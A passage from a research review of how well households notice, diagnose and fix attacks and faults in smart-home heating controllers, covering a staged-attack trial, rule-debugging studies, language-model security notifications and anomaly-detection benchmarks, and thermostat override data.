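The closest test of whether residents can oversee a heating controller ran in ten English households from January to March 2023. Eighteen adults lived with Squid, the controller from the worked example, while researchers attacked it. Unlike the residents in the previous experiment, they had a log of the controller's decisions, a manual mode and training in recognising attacks, and they knew from the start of the attack period that attacks were coming.

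Vasalou and colleagues describe how the households dealt with the attacks, and McAreavey and colleagues describe how well the households understood the controller. Both papers are based on the same households and interviews, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### How the trial worked

Each household had one Squid valve, on a radiator in a room that people used often, and a tablet that ran only the Squid app. Residents used the controller normally for three weeks (two in one household) and taught it their preferences. The controller responded to prices from a 2019 tariff, because in early 2023 the energy crisis kept live prices close to the 35-pence ceiling. The residents' bills did not depend on these prices.

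The researchers then returned to give a 30-minute lesson on attacks. They poisoned a profile while the residents watched, pointed out the signs, and showed them how to reset and retrain the profile. They said other attacks might look different but demonstrated only this one. Over the next four weeks, each household went through six attacks, two of each kind, at unannounced times.

| Attack | What the researchers did | What the app showed | Remedy |
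|---|---|---|---|
| Simple poisoning | Entered 40 false overrides, alternating between 7.5 °C and 10 °C, in 20 minutes | The false overrides, very low targets, gauge in the red | Reset the profile |
| Concealed poisoning | Entered the same overrides over an hour and hid them from the log | Very low targets, gauge in the red | Reset the profile |
| False prices | Tripled the energy price for five hours | High prices, low targets, normal gauge | Switch to manual mode and tell the provider |

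With the published starting values and a price of 10 pence, forty false overrides lower the target temperature from 19.5 °C to 9.5 °C. If the resident then sets 20 °C ten times at the same price, the target recovers only to 11.5 °C, so in practice only a reset could repair the profile.

The gauge in the table is a dial that shows how sharply the controller lowers the target as the price rises. Four blue segments cover the usual range, with a red segment at each end. Poisoning moves the reading into the red because the false entries distort the learned response to price, but false prices don't change the reading.

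Residents could also open a diagnostic tool on their phones. They answered four or five questions about what they could see in Squid, with a picture of where to look, and the tool then showed whether there was an attack. If there was, a one-minute video explained the cause and the remedy. Vasalou and colleagues kept the tool separate from Squid because an attacker who controlled the app could also have manipulated a tool inside it.

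### Noticing

The households noticed nearly every poisoning attack and fewer than half of the price attacks.

| | Simple poisoning | Concealed poisoning | False prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the trial | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Noticed | 20 | 19 | About 8 |
| Identified correctly with the tool | 90% | 45% | 10% |
| Correction | Households reset the profile, the right action | Households reset the profile, the right action | No household that registered the attack took the right action |

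The published figures differ slightly. Vasalou and colleagues report that households noticed 48 of the 60 attacks. But they also say that five households identified a price attack and that three of these caught both price attacks, which makes eight price detections and a total of 47. Later in the paper, they say that four households registered a price attack. Four households could have caught at most eight price attacks, so the total of 48 fits only with five. The discrepancy is too small to matter here, because both totals are about 80% of the attacks.

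The log was the most useful sign of an attack, but the residents had made little use of it before the warning. After the first three weeks, McAreavey and colleagues asked them to rank six parts of the app by how much they used each, and the log came fifth. Once they expected attacks, every participant said they used it more. One man had said earlier that he would look at the log only if something went wrong. A log may therefore help a resident who already suspects a problem much more than one who doesn't.

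Some people looked only for overrides that nobody at home had made. This method works for simple poisoning but can't reveal concealed poisoning or a false price. Residents who caught the concealed attacks often noticed them by looking at the gauge. One woman saw that the gauge was wrong although she found nothing in the log. Another saw it "going haywire" once but seems not to have trusted it as evidence of an attack.

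Feeling the cold also helped, and seven participants said they had relied on it. One man noticed two attacks because the room with the Squid valve was cold while another room was hot. He could make this comparison only because the controller ran a single radiator. The valve's motor also buzzed more often during the poisoning attacks, and one couple heard it clicking during dinner. The sound did not help in four of the ten households.

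Fifteen of the 18 participants looked for attacks, often every day, checking after dinner or once the children were asleep. In less than four weeks, five of them had stopped looking and instead waited until they felt or heard something, even though the trial paid people to find attacks. Debora (the participants' names are pseudonyms) said her household had actively looked for the first attacks, but by the last ones she had forgotten about them until she realised the room was cold.

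### False alarms

Five households raised eight false alarms between them. In several homes, the valve buzzed because of ordinary hardware problems. In another, the room felt colder than the display showed because the radiator valve and the main thermostat measured temperature in different places. Others misread the normal behaviour of a profile that had returned to its starting values.

The gauge caused some of the confusion. Three participants pushed it into the red through ordinary use, yet two of them still used it as their main way of detecting attacks.

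The formula that McAreavey and colleagues published for the gauge shows how easily this could happen. The right-hand red segment begins where the price sensitivity exceeds

(preferred temperature − 12.2) / 35.

A new profile has a preferred temperature of 22 °C, a sensitivity of 0.245 and a limit of 0.28, so its sensitivity starts close to the limit. Suppose a thrifty resident twice sets 18 °C when the price is 10 pence. The sensitivity rises to 0.282, the preferred temperature falls to 21.6 °C, and the limit falls with it to 0.269. The gauge is now in the red only because the resident likes a cool room. Carrie, who lived alone, had this problem and said her gauge was so often in the red that she found attacks hard to spot.

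The participants were good at recognising poisoning attacks, which corrupted a profile, and much worse at recognising false prices. The trial had 280 household-days, of which at least 220 contained no new attack. If each of those 220 days counts as one chance to raise a false alarm, the false-alarm rate was about 4%, and d′ was roughly 3.8 for the poisoning attacks and 1.5 for the false prices. Counting by the hour or the week would change these values, but the gap between the two kinds of attack would remain.

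### Diagnosis

With the tool, people correctly diagnosed 90% of simple poisoning attacks, 45% of concealed ones and 10% of price attacks. In most of the errors, people answered the questions as if they were facing the attack from the training session.

These percentages are probably shares of all 20 attacks of each kind, including those that nobody noticed, which would mean 9 correct diagnoses of concealed poisoning and 2 of false prices. Vasalou and colleagues say that people answered the tool incorrectly 60% of the time for these two kinds of attack together, which is consistent with 11 correct diagnoses out of the 27 attacks noticed (41%). If so, households that noticed a price attack diagnosed it correctly about a quarter of the time, and the 10% is low both because households missed attacks and because they misdiagnosed some that they noticed.

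Vasalou and colleagues describe a vicious cycle: people gave the answers they had learned in training, the tool then identified the attack as the one from training, and this convinced them that all attacks were alike. Maya complained that the tool gave the same information every time. Nearly everyone watched the explanatory video only once, after their first attack, which in all but one case was simple poisoning. Only Carrie kept watching the videos and recognised that the tool could lead to different answers.

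In a third of the attacks, and at least once in every household, somebody reset the profile before opening the tool. They said they were cooking or had a deadline, and by then they felt confident they knew what to do. But a reset returns the gauge to normal, which removes one of the signs the tool relied on. Some of the wrong diagnoses may have come from people trying to describe evidence they had already erased.

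Residents who mistook concealed poisoning for simple poisoning still reset the profile, which was the remedy for both attacks, so the wrong diagnosis did no harm. Diagnosis mattered only when the remedies differed, as with false prices, which residents nearly always failed to diagnose.

### Correction

The residents used resets for almost everything. According to McAreavey and colleagues, households reset a single profile 6.1 times on average during the four weeks of attacks and reset all their profiles 0.2 times, or about 63 resets across the ten homes. Some may have been practice during the training session, but subtracting one per household still leaves about 53, more than the 40 attacks that a reset could repair.

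Some people reset a profile for reassurance. Carrie did so after the tool told her there was no attack, because she had come to feel that a reset was needed "to be safe and sure". Another participant called resetting a "low-cost action".

Resetting a profile erased the household's preferences, and eight households did not consistently retrain the profile afterwards. Some did not realise they had to, and others found the starting values good enough. One man gave up because retraining took effort and another attack might undo it. Overrides fell from about ten per household per week before the attacks to about five during them.

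Resetting also made later attacks harder to recognise. Most participants did not understand well how a fresh profile behaves, and when prices are high, such a profile can set targets that look like the result of an attack. One couple's profile kept lowering the target to about 15 °C although they repeatedly set it to 18 °C. They decided that this was not an attack, but they could not explain it.

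The timing of a reset also mattered. If a resident reset the profile ten minutes into a simple poisoning attack, the remaining 20 false entries would still lower the new target to about 10 °C at a price of 10 pence. Resetting was the right remedy, but the resident had to do it again after the attack ended.

Almost nobody used manual mode, the remedy for false prices. The ten households switched to it about six times in total during the four weeks of attacks, and the published mean and standard deviation imply that one household made five of those switches. None of the households that noticed a price attack took the right action.

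Squid's design was partly to blame. Manual mode lasted only an hour at a time, so anyone who wanted to keep the room warm through a five-hour attack had to switch to it five times and put up with a radiator that was always on. An ordinary override also gave an hour of heat and let the resident choose the temperature, though the controller learned something false about price from it.

A price attack also ended after five hours regardless of what the resident did. A resident who responded with a reset would see normal targets return later that evening and could reasonably conclude that the reset had worked.

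### When the high price explains the cold

During a price attack, some participants noticed the low temperature, saw the high price and concluded that the controller was working correctly. Vasalou and colleagues report two such participants in one passage and three in another.

They understood the controller correctly but wrongly accepted the price. Maya reasoned that perhaps the controller thought the price was very high and had therefore set something like 7 °C. Vasalou and colleagues quote this as an example of explaining the attack away, while McAreavey and colleagues quote nearly the same words as an example of detecting it. Her remark fits both readings, because a resident can understand why the target is low without suspecting that the price is false. Since two teams working from the same interviews disagree about this, the figure of about eight price attacks noticed is less certain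 than it looks.

On another occasion Maya saw a target of 15 °C and suspected an attack. She checked the chart, found that 15 °C was right for a price of about 30 pence, and was reassured. McAreavey and colleagues count this as an avoided false alarm. The check shows that the profile is sound but doesn't verify the price.

Simone also saw that the low target followed from the high price, which made her doubt that anything was wrong. But she got further, realizing that changing the price would be another way to attack. She could not have learned this from the chart, because it was consistent with the target.

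Knowing the tariff would have helped residents notice the price attack. The attack tripled the price shown in the app, so the trial's average of 12.5 pence became 37.5, above the tariff's ceiling of 35. Whenever the true price was above about 11.7 pence, the app showed a price that the tariff did not allow, but the residents had nothing to compare it with. One man said that 20 pence could be all right and that, for all he knew, 50 might be too. Twelve of the 18 ignored the price and looked only for odd temperatures. Several were surprised to learn of the price attack, and two of them explained that they expected energy prices to be regulated and relied on the provider for their bills.

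The trial itself may partly explain this weakness. The prices were historical and the residents did not pay them, and one woman said she had completely forgotten about them. Customers who pay half-hourly prices would have a reason to learn what a normal price is.

### How far the results carry over

The households had a lot of help noticing attacks. They had seen a live attack and knew more would follow. On top of £120 in vouchers for taking part, they earned £10 for each attack they diagnosed, up to £60, and lost nothing for a false alarm. The researchers timed the attacks for when people said they were usually at home, and called every week to check on them. The false overrides alternated between two temperatures to make sure the valve would buzz. One participant said having a separate tablet for the heating was a good reminder to look at it.

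The participants were also unusually well equipped for the task. All but one had a higher education, and all were confident with technology. The researchers had recruited nine of the ten households through their own networks.

Other features of the trial made oversight harder. The residents had only three weeks' experience with the controller, and their repeated resets kept changing how it behaved. As Maya pointed out, the attack affected one radiator, so they had less reason to care than if the whole house had gone cold. The tablet's small screen made the charts hard to read.

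The detection rate of about 80% would probably have been much lower without the warning, the money and the lesson. In the experiment in which residents got no warning, nobody concluded that a hacker was responsible. We can't tell from the trial how much each kind of help contributed, because every household had all of them. A comparison group with the log but no warning would have shown the effect of the log alone.

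The poisoning attacks were also crude. Vasalou and colleagues describe the false temperatures as unrealistically low, and a resident would be unlikely to mistake a target of 7 °C for a normal one. Mara noticed a drop in temperature during the trial but dismissed it because it was not "drastic" enough to be an attack. An attacker who entered 16 °C 40 times would lower the 10-pence target to 16 °C, and a resident might attribute the change to the price. The gauge would still turn red, but it does so in thrifty households even without an attack.

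Finally, the researchers staged attacks but no faults, so the trial provides little evidence about whether residents notice a sticking valve or a badly placed sensor. The results list the few faults that did occur, such as the valves that buzzed for mechanical reasons, as causes of false alarms.

### How many alarms would be real?

In the trial, 48 of 56 alarms (86%) were real. The share was so high partly because the researchers attacked every household six times in four weeks. Attacks are much rarer outside a trial, so with the same skill at detecting them, a much smaller share of alarms would be real.

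Suppose a household suffers one attack in ten years. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the calculation, and nothing in the trial bears on it. Suppose also that the residents perform as they did in the trial, with 80% detection and 0.8 false alarms per household every four weeks. Ten years contain about 130 four-week periods, so the household raises about 104 false alarms and has a 0.8 chance of detecting the one real attack. The expected share of real alarms is

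0.8 / (0.8 + 104) = 0.8%.

If the household raised a twentieth as many false alarms, it would raise about 5.2 in ten years, and the share of its alarms that were real would rise to 13%. The table shows the same calculation for other attack rates.

| Attacks per household | Real alarms at the trial's false-alarm rate | Real alarms at a twentieth of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years (assumed) | 0.8% | 13% |
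| One a year (assumed) | 7% | 61% |
| Six in four weeks (as in the trial) | 86% | 99% |

Few real households would keep raising false alarms at the trial's rate for ten years. People who are not expecting an attack raise fewer false alarms, which makes each report more credible, but they also miss more attacks. If they detected 10% of attacks and raised one false alarm in ten years, about 9% of their alarms would be real.

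The diagnostic tool might help with this problem. In all eight false alarms, the residents used it to establish that there was no attack. If it worked as well in everyday life, people could be quick to suspect an attack and use the tool to check. Eight cases are too few to rely on, though. A tool that wrongly confirmed 30% of false alarms would still have about a 6% chance of getting all eight right, and cutting false alarms to a twentieth means dismissing 95% of them. People would also have to keep using the tool, and many of these participants had begun to see it as unnecessary within the month.

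The calculation is also too harsh in counting every alarm without an attack as worthless, since a valve that buzzes for mechanical reasons may still need attention. Residents will be right more often if they report "something is wrong with my heating" instead of "I have been hacked", and the provider can then look for the cause.

### Residents as sensors

Vasalou and colleagues argue for making users part of the defence, whereas security designers often treat them as a weakness and try to keep them out of the process. They point out that British policy already expects citizens to manage their own security risks, so people need devices that make this possible. They also draw on the idea of humans as sensors, in which people report what they perceive and somebody else can act on it. They say their trial supports this idea because participants consistently detected attacks.

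Their data support the first half of that idea better than the second. Warned residents with several kinds of evidence noticed attacks that had a lasting effect on the room and the profile. But they rarely identified the cause when it differed from the one they had practised, and they applied the same remedy whatever had happened. Vasalou and colleagues accept much of this and suggest that controllers should offer one safe first action for any suspected attack, such as pausing the automation, which would give the resident time to investigate without erasing anything. They also suggest that the valve's display could flicker when something looks abnormal, to reach people who have stopped opening the app.

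Reports from residents would be most useful if a company could pool them. Suppose a heating provider has 10,000 customers who raise false alarms at a twentieth of the trial's rate, and only 1% of customers report a price attack that reaches every home. The provider would receive about 14 false reports on an ordinary day and 100 extra reports on the day of the attack. Such a surge would be a good reason to check the price feed, though it would not prove an attack, because cold weather would also produce clusters of complaints. Residents could report the cold without knowing its cause. An intruder in a single household's account would produce at most one report, so counting reports would not reveal the intrusion.

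Most participants found it hard to believe that anyone would go to so much trouble to make one radiator cold. They found the attacks more plausible when McAreavey and colleagues' interviewers suggested that these could be part of a larger attack on the energy grid, but then they generally thought that the software company or the energy provider should be responsible for the defence.

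## Tests of rules, alerts and explanations

The households in the Squid trial had to notice an attack, diagnose it and correct it, often while cooking dinner, so it is hard to tell how well they would have managed each step alone. Online and laboratory tests can separate the steps. In some tests, people look for a problem that may or may not exist, while in others researchers tell them what has gone wrong and measure whether they can find the cause and fix it. Few of these tests involve heating, and none exposes participants to a cold room, but the tasks are ones that a resident with a faulty controller would also face.

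### Spotting an infected camera

A hacked device can keep working normally for its owner. Mirai, malware that spread through poorly protected home devices in 2016, joins infected devices into a botnet, a network that an attacker uses to flood a website with traffic until it fails. McDermott, Isaacs and Petrovski (2019), in *Evaluating Awareness and Perception of Botnet Activity within Consumer Internet-of-Things (IoT) Networks*, tested whether people can tell when a camera is taking part in a botnet.

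Researchers infected two home cameras with Mirai inside a closed network and made four one-minute recordings. Two showed the camera's video, one during an attack and one without. The other two showed Wireshark, a program that lists the data packets crossing a network, during two kinds of flood attack, SYN and GREIP. In an online survey, 158 people watched the recordings and marked the ten-second periods in which they thought an attack was happening, or answered that they did not know.

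McDermott and colleagues saw no symptoms in the video themselves; the infected camera streamed as smoothly as before. For the video with an attack, 59% of participants said they did not know, compared with 61% for the video without one. The table uses the published counts to compare how often participants marked ten-second periods with and without an attack.

| Recording | Marked, attack under way | Marked, no attack under way | d′ |
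|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 19% | 19% | 0.0 |
| Wireshark, SYN flood | 53% | 23% | 0.8 |
| Wireshark, GREIP flood | 27% | 25% | 0.1 |

People did no better than chance with the video or with the Wireshark recording of the GREIP flood. They did better with the recording of the SYN flood because Wireshark displayed its packets as black bands with red text. One novice wrote, "Maybe the black bits with red writing may be something bad?" Wireshark displayed the GREIP flood differently, and the extra data barely helped. Even so, when asked about the two recordings together, three-quarters of those who answered said that they had made the task easier.

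The published accuracy scores look better, at 60% for the SYN flood and 37% for the GREIP flood, but the scoring was lenient. Ninety-five people got credit for the SYN flood although only 76 marked the first of its two periods, so marking either one must have been enough. Someone who marked every period would apparently have got a perfect score.

Technical knowledge was clearly linked to scores on only one of the two recordings. On GREIP, 9% of self-described novices got credit, compared with 40% of intermediate users, 40% of advanced users and five of the eight experts. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance if knowledge had no effect (p = 0.013). On SYN, scores rose from 48% among novices to 75% among experts, but chance could easily produce that pattern (p = 0.423). McDermott and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion in both cases. They read a low p-value as evidence against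 the hypothesis that accuracy rises with knowledge, but their test's null hypothesis is that knowledge makes no difference.

Even the significant result may reflect users' readiness to report an attack more than their ability to detect one. On the video with no attack, only 17% of novices reported one, compared with 44% of intermediate and 47% of advanced users. The intermediate and advanced users were no more likely to be marked correct on the GREIP flood than to report a nonexistent attack. Only the experts did clearly better, with 63% marked correct on the flood and 13% reporting a nonexistent attack, but this is weak evidence because there were only eight of them. The comparison is also rough because there was no Wireshark recording of a healthy camera.

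An infected heating controller could likewise hold a room at 20 °C all winter while attacking someone else's website. The resident would feel and hear nothing unusual and find no sign of the attack in the log, so somebody else would have to tell them about it. When McDermott and colleagues asked people how they would feel about a device that was infected but still worked, 84% said they would be concerned or very concerned.

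### Predicting what a rule will do

Many home systems let residents write their own rules, such as "IF the front door opens, THEN turn on the hall light". Researchers call this trigger-action programming. Residents can read such a rule in full, unlike a learned preference, so a faulty rule should be among the easier faults to diagnose.

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) reports an experiment in which 153 people read prepared rules and predicted what the rules would do. Half the rules contained one of ten classes of bug, which involved the flow of control between rules, timing, or users' mistaken expectations. Most classes of bug made a rule's behaviour harder to predict correctly. Someone who can't work out what a faulty rule does has no reason to suspect it when a room is cold.

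Users often have difficulty with the difference between an event and a state, which Huang and Cakmak, in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, say earlier work had neglected. "The temperature falls below 18 °C" is a momentary event, while "the temperature is below 18 °C" is a state that may last all night. Suppose a system treats the IF part of a rule as an event, and a resident writes "IF the temperature falls below 18 °C, THEN turn on the heating" when the room is already at 16 °C. The temperature can't fall past 18 °C from there, so the heating stays off. A resident who takes the IF part as a state will find nothing wrong with the rule and may call someone to look at the boiler.

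### Repairing a rule that has gone wrong

In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) watched people make this mistake and many others. Their experiment comes closest to testing diagnosis and correction alone, because they told participants what the problem was.

Thirty people spent a total of 84 hours on five tasks in a three-dimensional simulation of a smart home. In each task they received a goal, a set of rules that almost achieved it, and a summary of the problem that left out its cause. For example, the rules might keep a bedroom bright but sometimes open the blind while the residents were asleep. Participants went through simulated daily routines, saw the rules go wrong, and then tried to repair them. Ten of them had only the ordinary screen for editing rules, while the other twenty had one of two experimental tools. Two researchers independently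 graded every repair from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (completely correct).

Without a tool, people mostly failed. In the easiest of the five tasks, which only required changing the time in one rule, five of the ten people produced a completely correct repair. No more than two did in each of the other four, and only one did in the task with the blind, so at most 12 of the 50 unaided repairs were completely correct. In three tasks, most of the repairs were completely incorrect.

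The rules had three parts: IF an event happens, WHILE a condition holds, THEN do something. People were confused about these three words in 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, and all 21 ended in failure, although everyone had taken a tutorial on them. Some people thought IF described a state rather than an event. Others added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule, expecting it to run at ten o'clock as well as at its usual times. Instead, the rule would almost never run, because the triggering event would have to happen at exactly ten.

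Another mistake was trying to fix a bad rule by adding an opposite one. In the blind task, one rule was "IF brightness falls below level 1, THEN open the blind". Some participants added a rule to close the blind at 10 pm and believed it would stay closed. But if the resident switched off a lamp at 10:30 pm, the brightness would fall and the blind would open again. The right repair was to use the outdoor light sensor to stop the rule from running when it was dark outside, but four of the ten participants did not realise the house had one. A heating override has a similar weakness.

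Participants often assumed that motion detectors detect whether a room is occupied, a misunderstanding that also matters for heating. If a rule lowers the target temperature after an hour without movement, a resident reading quietly on the sofa would get cold. The log would correctly show that the sensor had detected no movement, but the resident might conclude that the sensor was broken.

Experience with programming helped a little, though the association fell just short of statistical significance. It also misled some people. In one task, seven people gave up because they wanted a loop that would check a garage sensor every so often, which the system did not support, although a single ordinary rule would have worked. Six of the seven had at least some programming experience.

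### Choosing a repair instead of writing one

Both of Zhang and colleagues' tools generated possible repairs and showed how each would have changed what the home had recently done. With one tool, the resident identified mistakes by marking on a timeline which events should or should not have happened. The other inferred mistakes from the resident's behaviour, so if someone closed the blind soon after the system had opened it, the tool treated the opening as an error.

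People who marked the errors themselves made significantly better repairs than the unaided group in three of the five tasks, while those whose tool inferred the errors did so in only one. In two of the tasks where inference gave no significant advantage, the residents in the scenario were asleep or absent when the problem occurred, so the software had little of their behaviour to learn from. A heating controller that learns from overrides has the same problem at night. It would also learn from an intruder's overrides, as it does in a poisoning attack, and a repair tool that relied on such evidence could change a rule that was already correct.

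Participants still needed to understand the rules when they used the tools. In the blind task, both tools generated the right repair, but only 50–60% of participants picked it. In 10 of the 100 sessions with a tool, participants rejected every correct repair they were offered. One woman rejected the repair that would have kept the blind shut because she thought an extra WHILE condition would make a rule run more often. Still, misunderstandings mattered less when participants only had to choose a repair. Those who misunderstood IF, WHILE or THEN reached a completely correct repair in 26 of 43 sessions with a tool, compared with none of 21 without one.

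Each group had only ten people, and they were repairing rules that somebody else had written for a house they did not live in. Someone repairing a rule they wrote for their own home would probably find the fault faster. But the study also made the task easier, because participants did not have to notice the fault or decide whether it was one, and they had a tutorial, a full history of the home and a researcher on the call.

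### When software flags a suspicious rule

Some tools check a home's rules and warn the resident before anything goes wrong. If one rule locks the door at sunset and another unlocks it at sunset, software can spot the conflict from the rules alone. Other mistakes depend on what the resident wanted. Palekar (2019) gives the example of someone who wrote a rule that runs whenever a light turns on but meant it to run only after 6 pm. The rule is logical as written, so a checker can't detect the mistake unless the resident points it out.

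McCall, Zeng and colleagues surveyed 447 people for *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* to find out whether residents could use such tools. Participants wrote policies stating how their devices should behave, looked for undesirable patterns in sets of rules and tried to correct errors. Their success depended heavily on the scenario. More than 90% wrote a suitable policy in some scenarios, and nobody did in others. Participants did not necessarily mind the patterns that the tools flag as problems.

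That last result makes false alarms harder to count. If a tool warns that two rules raise the heating at the same time, and the resident wanted that, the tool has correctly found an overlap but the resident sees a false alarm. A few such warnings would give people good reason to ignore later ones, which might include a warning about the front door.

Explaining conflicts between rules may help users deal with them. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) describes a tool that highlights possible problems and lets the user step through what the rules would do. In an exploratory study, it helped 15 people identify and understand problems in rules. *My IoT Puzzle* reports that feedback and explanations helped people understand and correct conflicts, but its study had only six participants. Both results are encouraging, but the samples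 are too small to show how often an ordinary household would correct its rules successfully.

### Warnings written by a language model

Intrusion detection software monitors a home's network traffic and raises an alert when it detects something suspicious. These alerts are meant for specialists, and a typical one reads "INDICATOR-SCAN ipEye SYN scan". In *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes*, Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to turn ten such alerts into 60 messages for the owners of speakers, locks, lamps and other devices. The messages were short or long, with two or four steps to follow, and the researchers asked for versions suited to beginners, intermediate users and experts.

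In an online study, 130 people each read 30 of the messages. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how easy it was to understand and how likely they would be to act on it.

| Level of the message | Liking | Understandability | Likelihood of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2.96 | 4.14 | 3.62 |
| Intermediate | 3.77 | 4.52 | 4.34 |
| Expert | 3.23 | 3.60 | 3.81 |

People preferred the intermediate messages whatever their own level of skill. They liked the beginner messages more, and said they were more likely to act on them, when the messages were longer, perhaps because the short ones offered so little. Some contained advice to consult a cybersecurity expert, which few people would do for a problem with a lamp. People said they were slightly more likely to act on the expert messages than on the beginner ones, even though the expert messages were the hardest to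 understand.

The ratings were modest throughout. The highest average for likelihood of acting was 4.34, on a scale with a midpoint of 4, among people who had to look at each message for at least 20 seconds. Someone who gets the same message on their phone while busy at home can dismiss it within a second.

These are opinions about imaginary events. Jüttner and colleagues did not measure whether people could carry out the steps, or whether the steps would have stopped the attack. They say an actionable message should help people tell real threats from false ones, but one of their own examples does not explain what happened or how to check whether it did. It tells the owner of an Amazon speaker that the system has found "a possible security problem", and advises them to unplug the speaker for 30 seconds, install any updates and change the Wi-Fi password.

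Generic steps like these could help against many intrusions, but they would not repair a poisoned heating profile, so a resident who followed every instruction would still come home to a cold room. In a system like Squid, the learned preference is stored on the company's server, so unplugging the device does not erase it. Changing the Wi-Fi password also does not keep out an intruder who has the password to the household's heating account.

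A stronger test would warn people about a real problem in their own home and later check whether the problem was gone. Internet providers are well placed to do this for infected devices because the malicious traffic crosses their networks. They would need a comparison group of customers who received no warning, since some infections end when someone restarts the device by chance.

### How well language models find faults in home data

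A well-written warning is useful only if the software raises it at the right time. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 4,400 samples of smart-home data, half of which contained an anomaly. Some samples were snapshots of 62 devices, with anomalies such as an air conditioner and a heater running together. Others were sequences averaging about 400 events, with anomalies such as a tap running for hours or a humidifier running while the air got steadily drier.

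The table gives the results for three of the strongest models. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Snapshots: hits | Snapshots: false alarms | d′ | Sequences: hits | Sequences: false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 85% | 30% | 1.6 | 80% | 59% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 47% | 1.1 | 91% | 78% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 5.5% | 2.1 | 49% | 22% | 0.7 |

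Zou and colleagues rank the models mainly by F1, a score that combines the share of anomalies a model finds with the share of its alarms that are real. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 on sequences, at 67.6%, but a program that called every sample anomalous would score 66.7%, because half the samples were anomalous. GPT-5 had slightly higher sensitivity on sequences and clearly higher sensitivity on snapshots, since it raised far fewer false alarms.

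Most household faults that develop over an evening look more like the sequences than the snapshots. Suppose GPT-5 checked one sequence each evening, and ten evenings in 1,000 were faulty. At the rates in the table, it would catch about five faults and raise about 220 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 45 would be real, and a resident would soon stop reading them. With snapshots, it would catch seven faults and raise 54 false alarms.

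The models had even more trouble identifying the cause. Zou and colleagues compared the devices each model named as the cause with the devices actually involved, using a score that is 1 when the two sets match and 0 when they do not overlap. The best average was 0.49 on snapshots and 0.37 on sequences. They also had another language model grade the explanations against human-written ones. Gemini 3 Pro gave an acceptable explanation for 74% of the snapshot anomalies in that test, and most models did so for less than 70%. On sequences, even the best model's average grade was below the acceptable level. A resident could therefore receive a correct alarm with a confidently worded explanation that names the wrong device.

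All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Showing the models a few worked examples raised their average F1 by 7.5 points on sequences and 9.8 on snapshots. The researchers also wrote the anomalies into otherwise normal data, much of which GPT-5 itself had generated, so error rates in a real home could be higher or lower.

Even a better model could not detect the false-price attack from the home's data alone, and neither could a resident reading the log. A very simple program with access to the supplier's published tariff could detect it by comparing that tariff with the price in the home's data.

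### What an alert leaves for the resident to do

Some of these studies measured whether anybody got the right answer, and one measured only what people thought of the help they received.

| Study | Step tested | Right answers measured? | Opinions measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDermott and colleagues | Noticing | Yes | Yes |
| *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* | Predicting a rule's behaviour, a part of diagnosis | Yes | No ratings reported |
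| Zhang and colleagues | Diagnosis and correction | Yes | Yes |
| McCall and colleagues | Recognising and correcting problem rules | Yes | Yes |
| Jüttner and colleagues | None (reactions to a warning) | No | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues | Noticing and diagnosis, by software | Yes | No |

The difference matters because people's opinions may not reflect a large gap in performance. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate the usability of the screen they had used, out of 100. The unaided group gave an average of 71.7, and the groups with tools gave 74.9 and 72.6, which are statistically indistinguishable. People who had mostly failed were about as satisfied as people who had often succeeded, presumably because many did not know they had failed. A company that tested its heating alerts with a satisfaction survey could likewise find its customers satisfied and wrongly conclude that the alerts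 were working.

An alert can tell residents about a problem they haven't noticed, even if they never open the log or the problem is an infection that has no effect in the home. But they still have to decide whether the alert is true, find the cause and choose a remedy, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that most people would get stuck at these steps.

Suppose 100 faults occur, residents get alerts about 90 of them, and they repair 24% of those, the most that the unaided group can have managed in the simulator. They would fix about 22 faults. Alerts for all 100 faults would raise this to 24, while a tool that doubled the repair rate would raise it to 43, even with alerts for only 90. The real percentages for heating are unknown, and some repairs, such as the successful resets in the Squid trial, are much easier than rewriting a rule.

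## What records from installed thermostats and heat pumps show

A connected thermostat stores the target temperature, the room temperature and every change the resident makes. Manufacturers and utilities therefore hold records from thousands of homes where nobody has told the residents to look for a fault or an attack. The records include the time of each change but not what the resident had noticed or wanted. Interview and diary studies provide some of the reasons, but for far fewer homes.

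### When a utility changes the temperature

Through demand response programmes, electricity utilities regularly change the target temperature in enrolled homes for a few hours to reduce peak demand, often by letting homes get warmer on summer afternoons. These changes resemble a mild attack on a home controller. As in the false-price attack, a decision made outside the home changes the target, and the resident can override it, but these households have agreed to the changes.

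*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran et al., 2021) covers events on 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. The average event began at around 3 pm and lasted three hours, and the overall override rate was 12.9%. The rate depended particularly on the outdoor temperature, the length of the event, how often residents usually changed the setting and their earlier experience of demand response.

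Other estimates are higher. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* used data donated by ecobee thermostat owners and found that users overrode 35% of the utility's interventions. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites an industry figure that up to 30% of participating households override them.

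A share of events is hard to compare with a share of households. A household with a 12.9% chance of overriding each event would have a 75% chance of overriding at least once in ten events. The real figure would be lower because the same households tend to override repeatedly. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 enrolled US households, lists earlier overrides among the factors that influence later ones.

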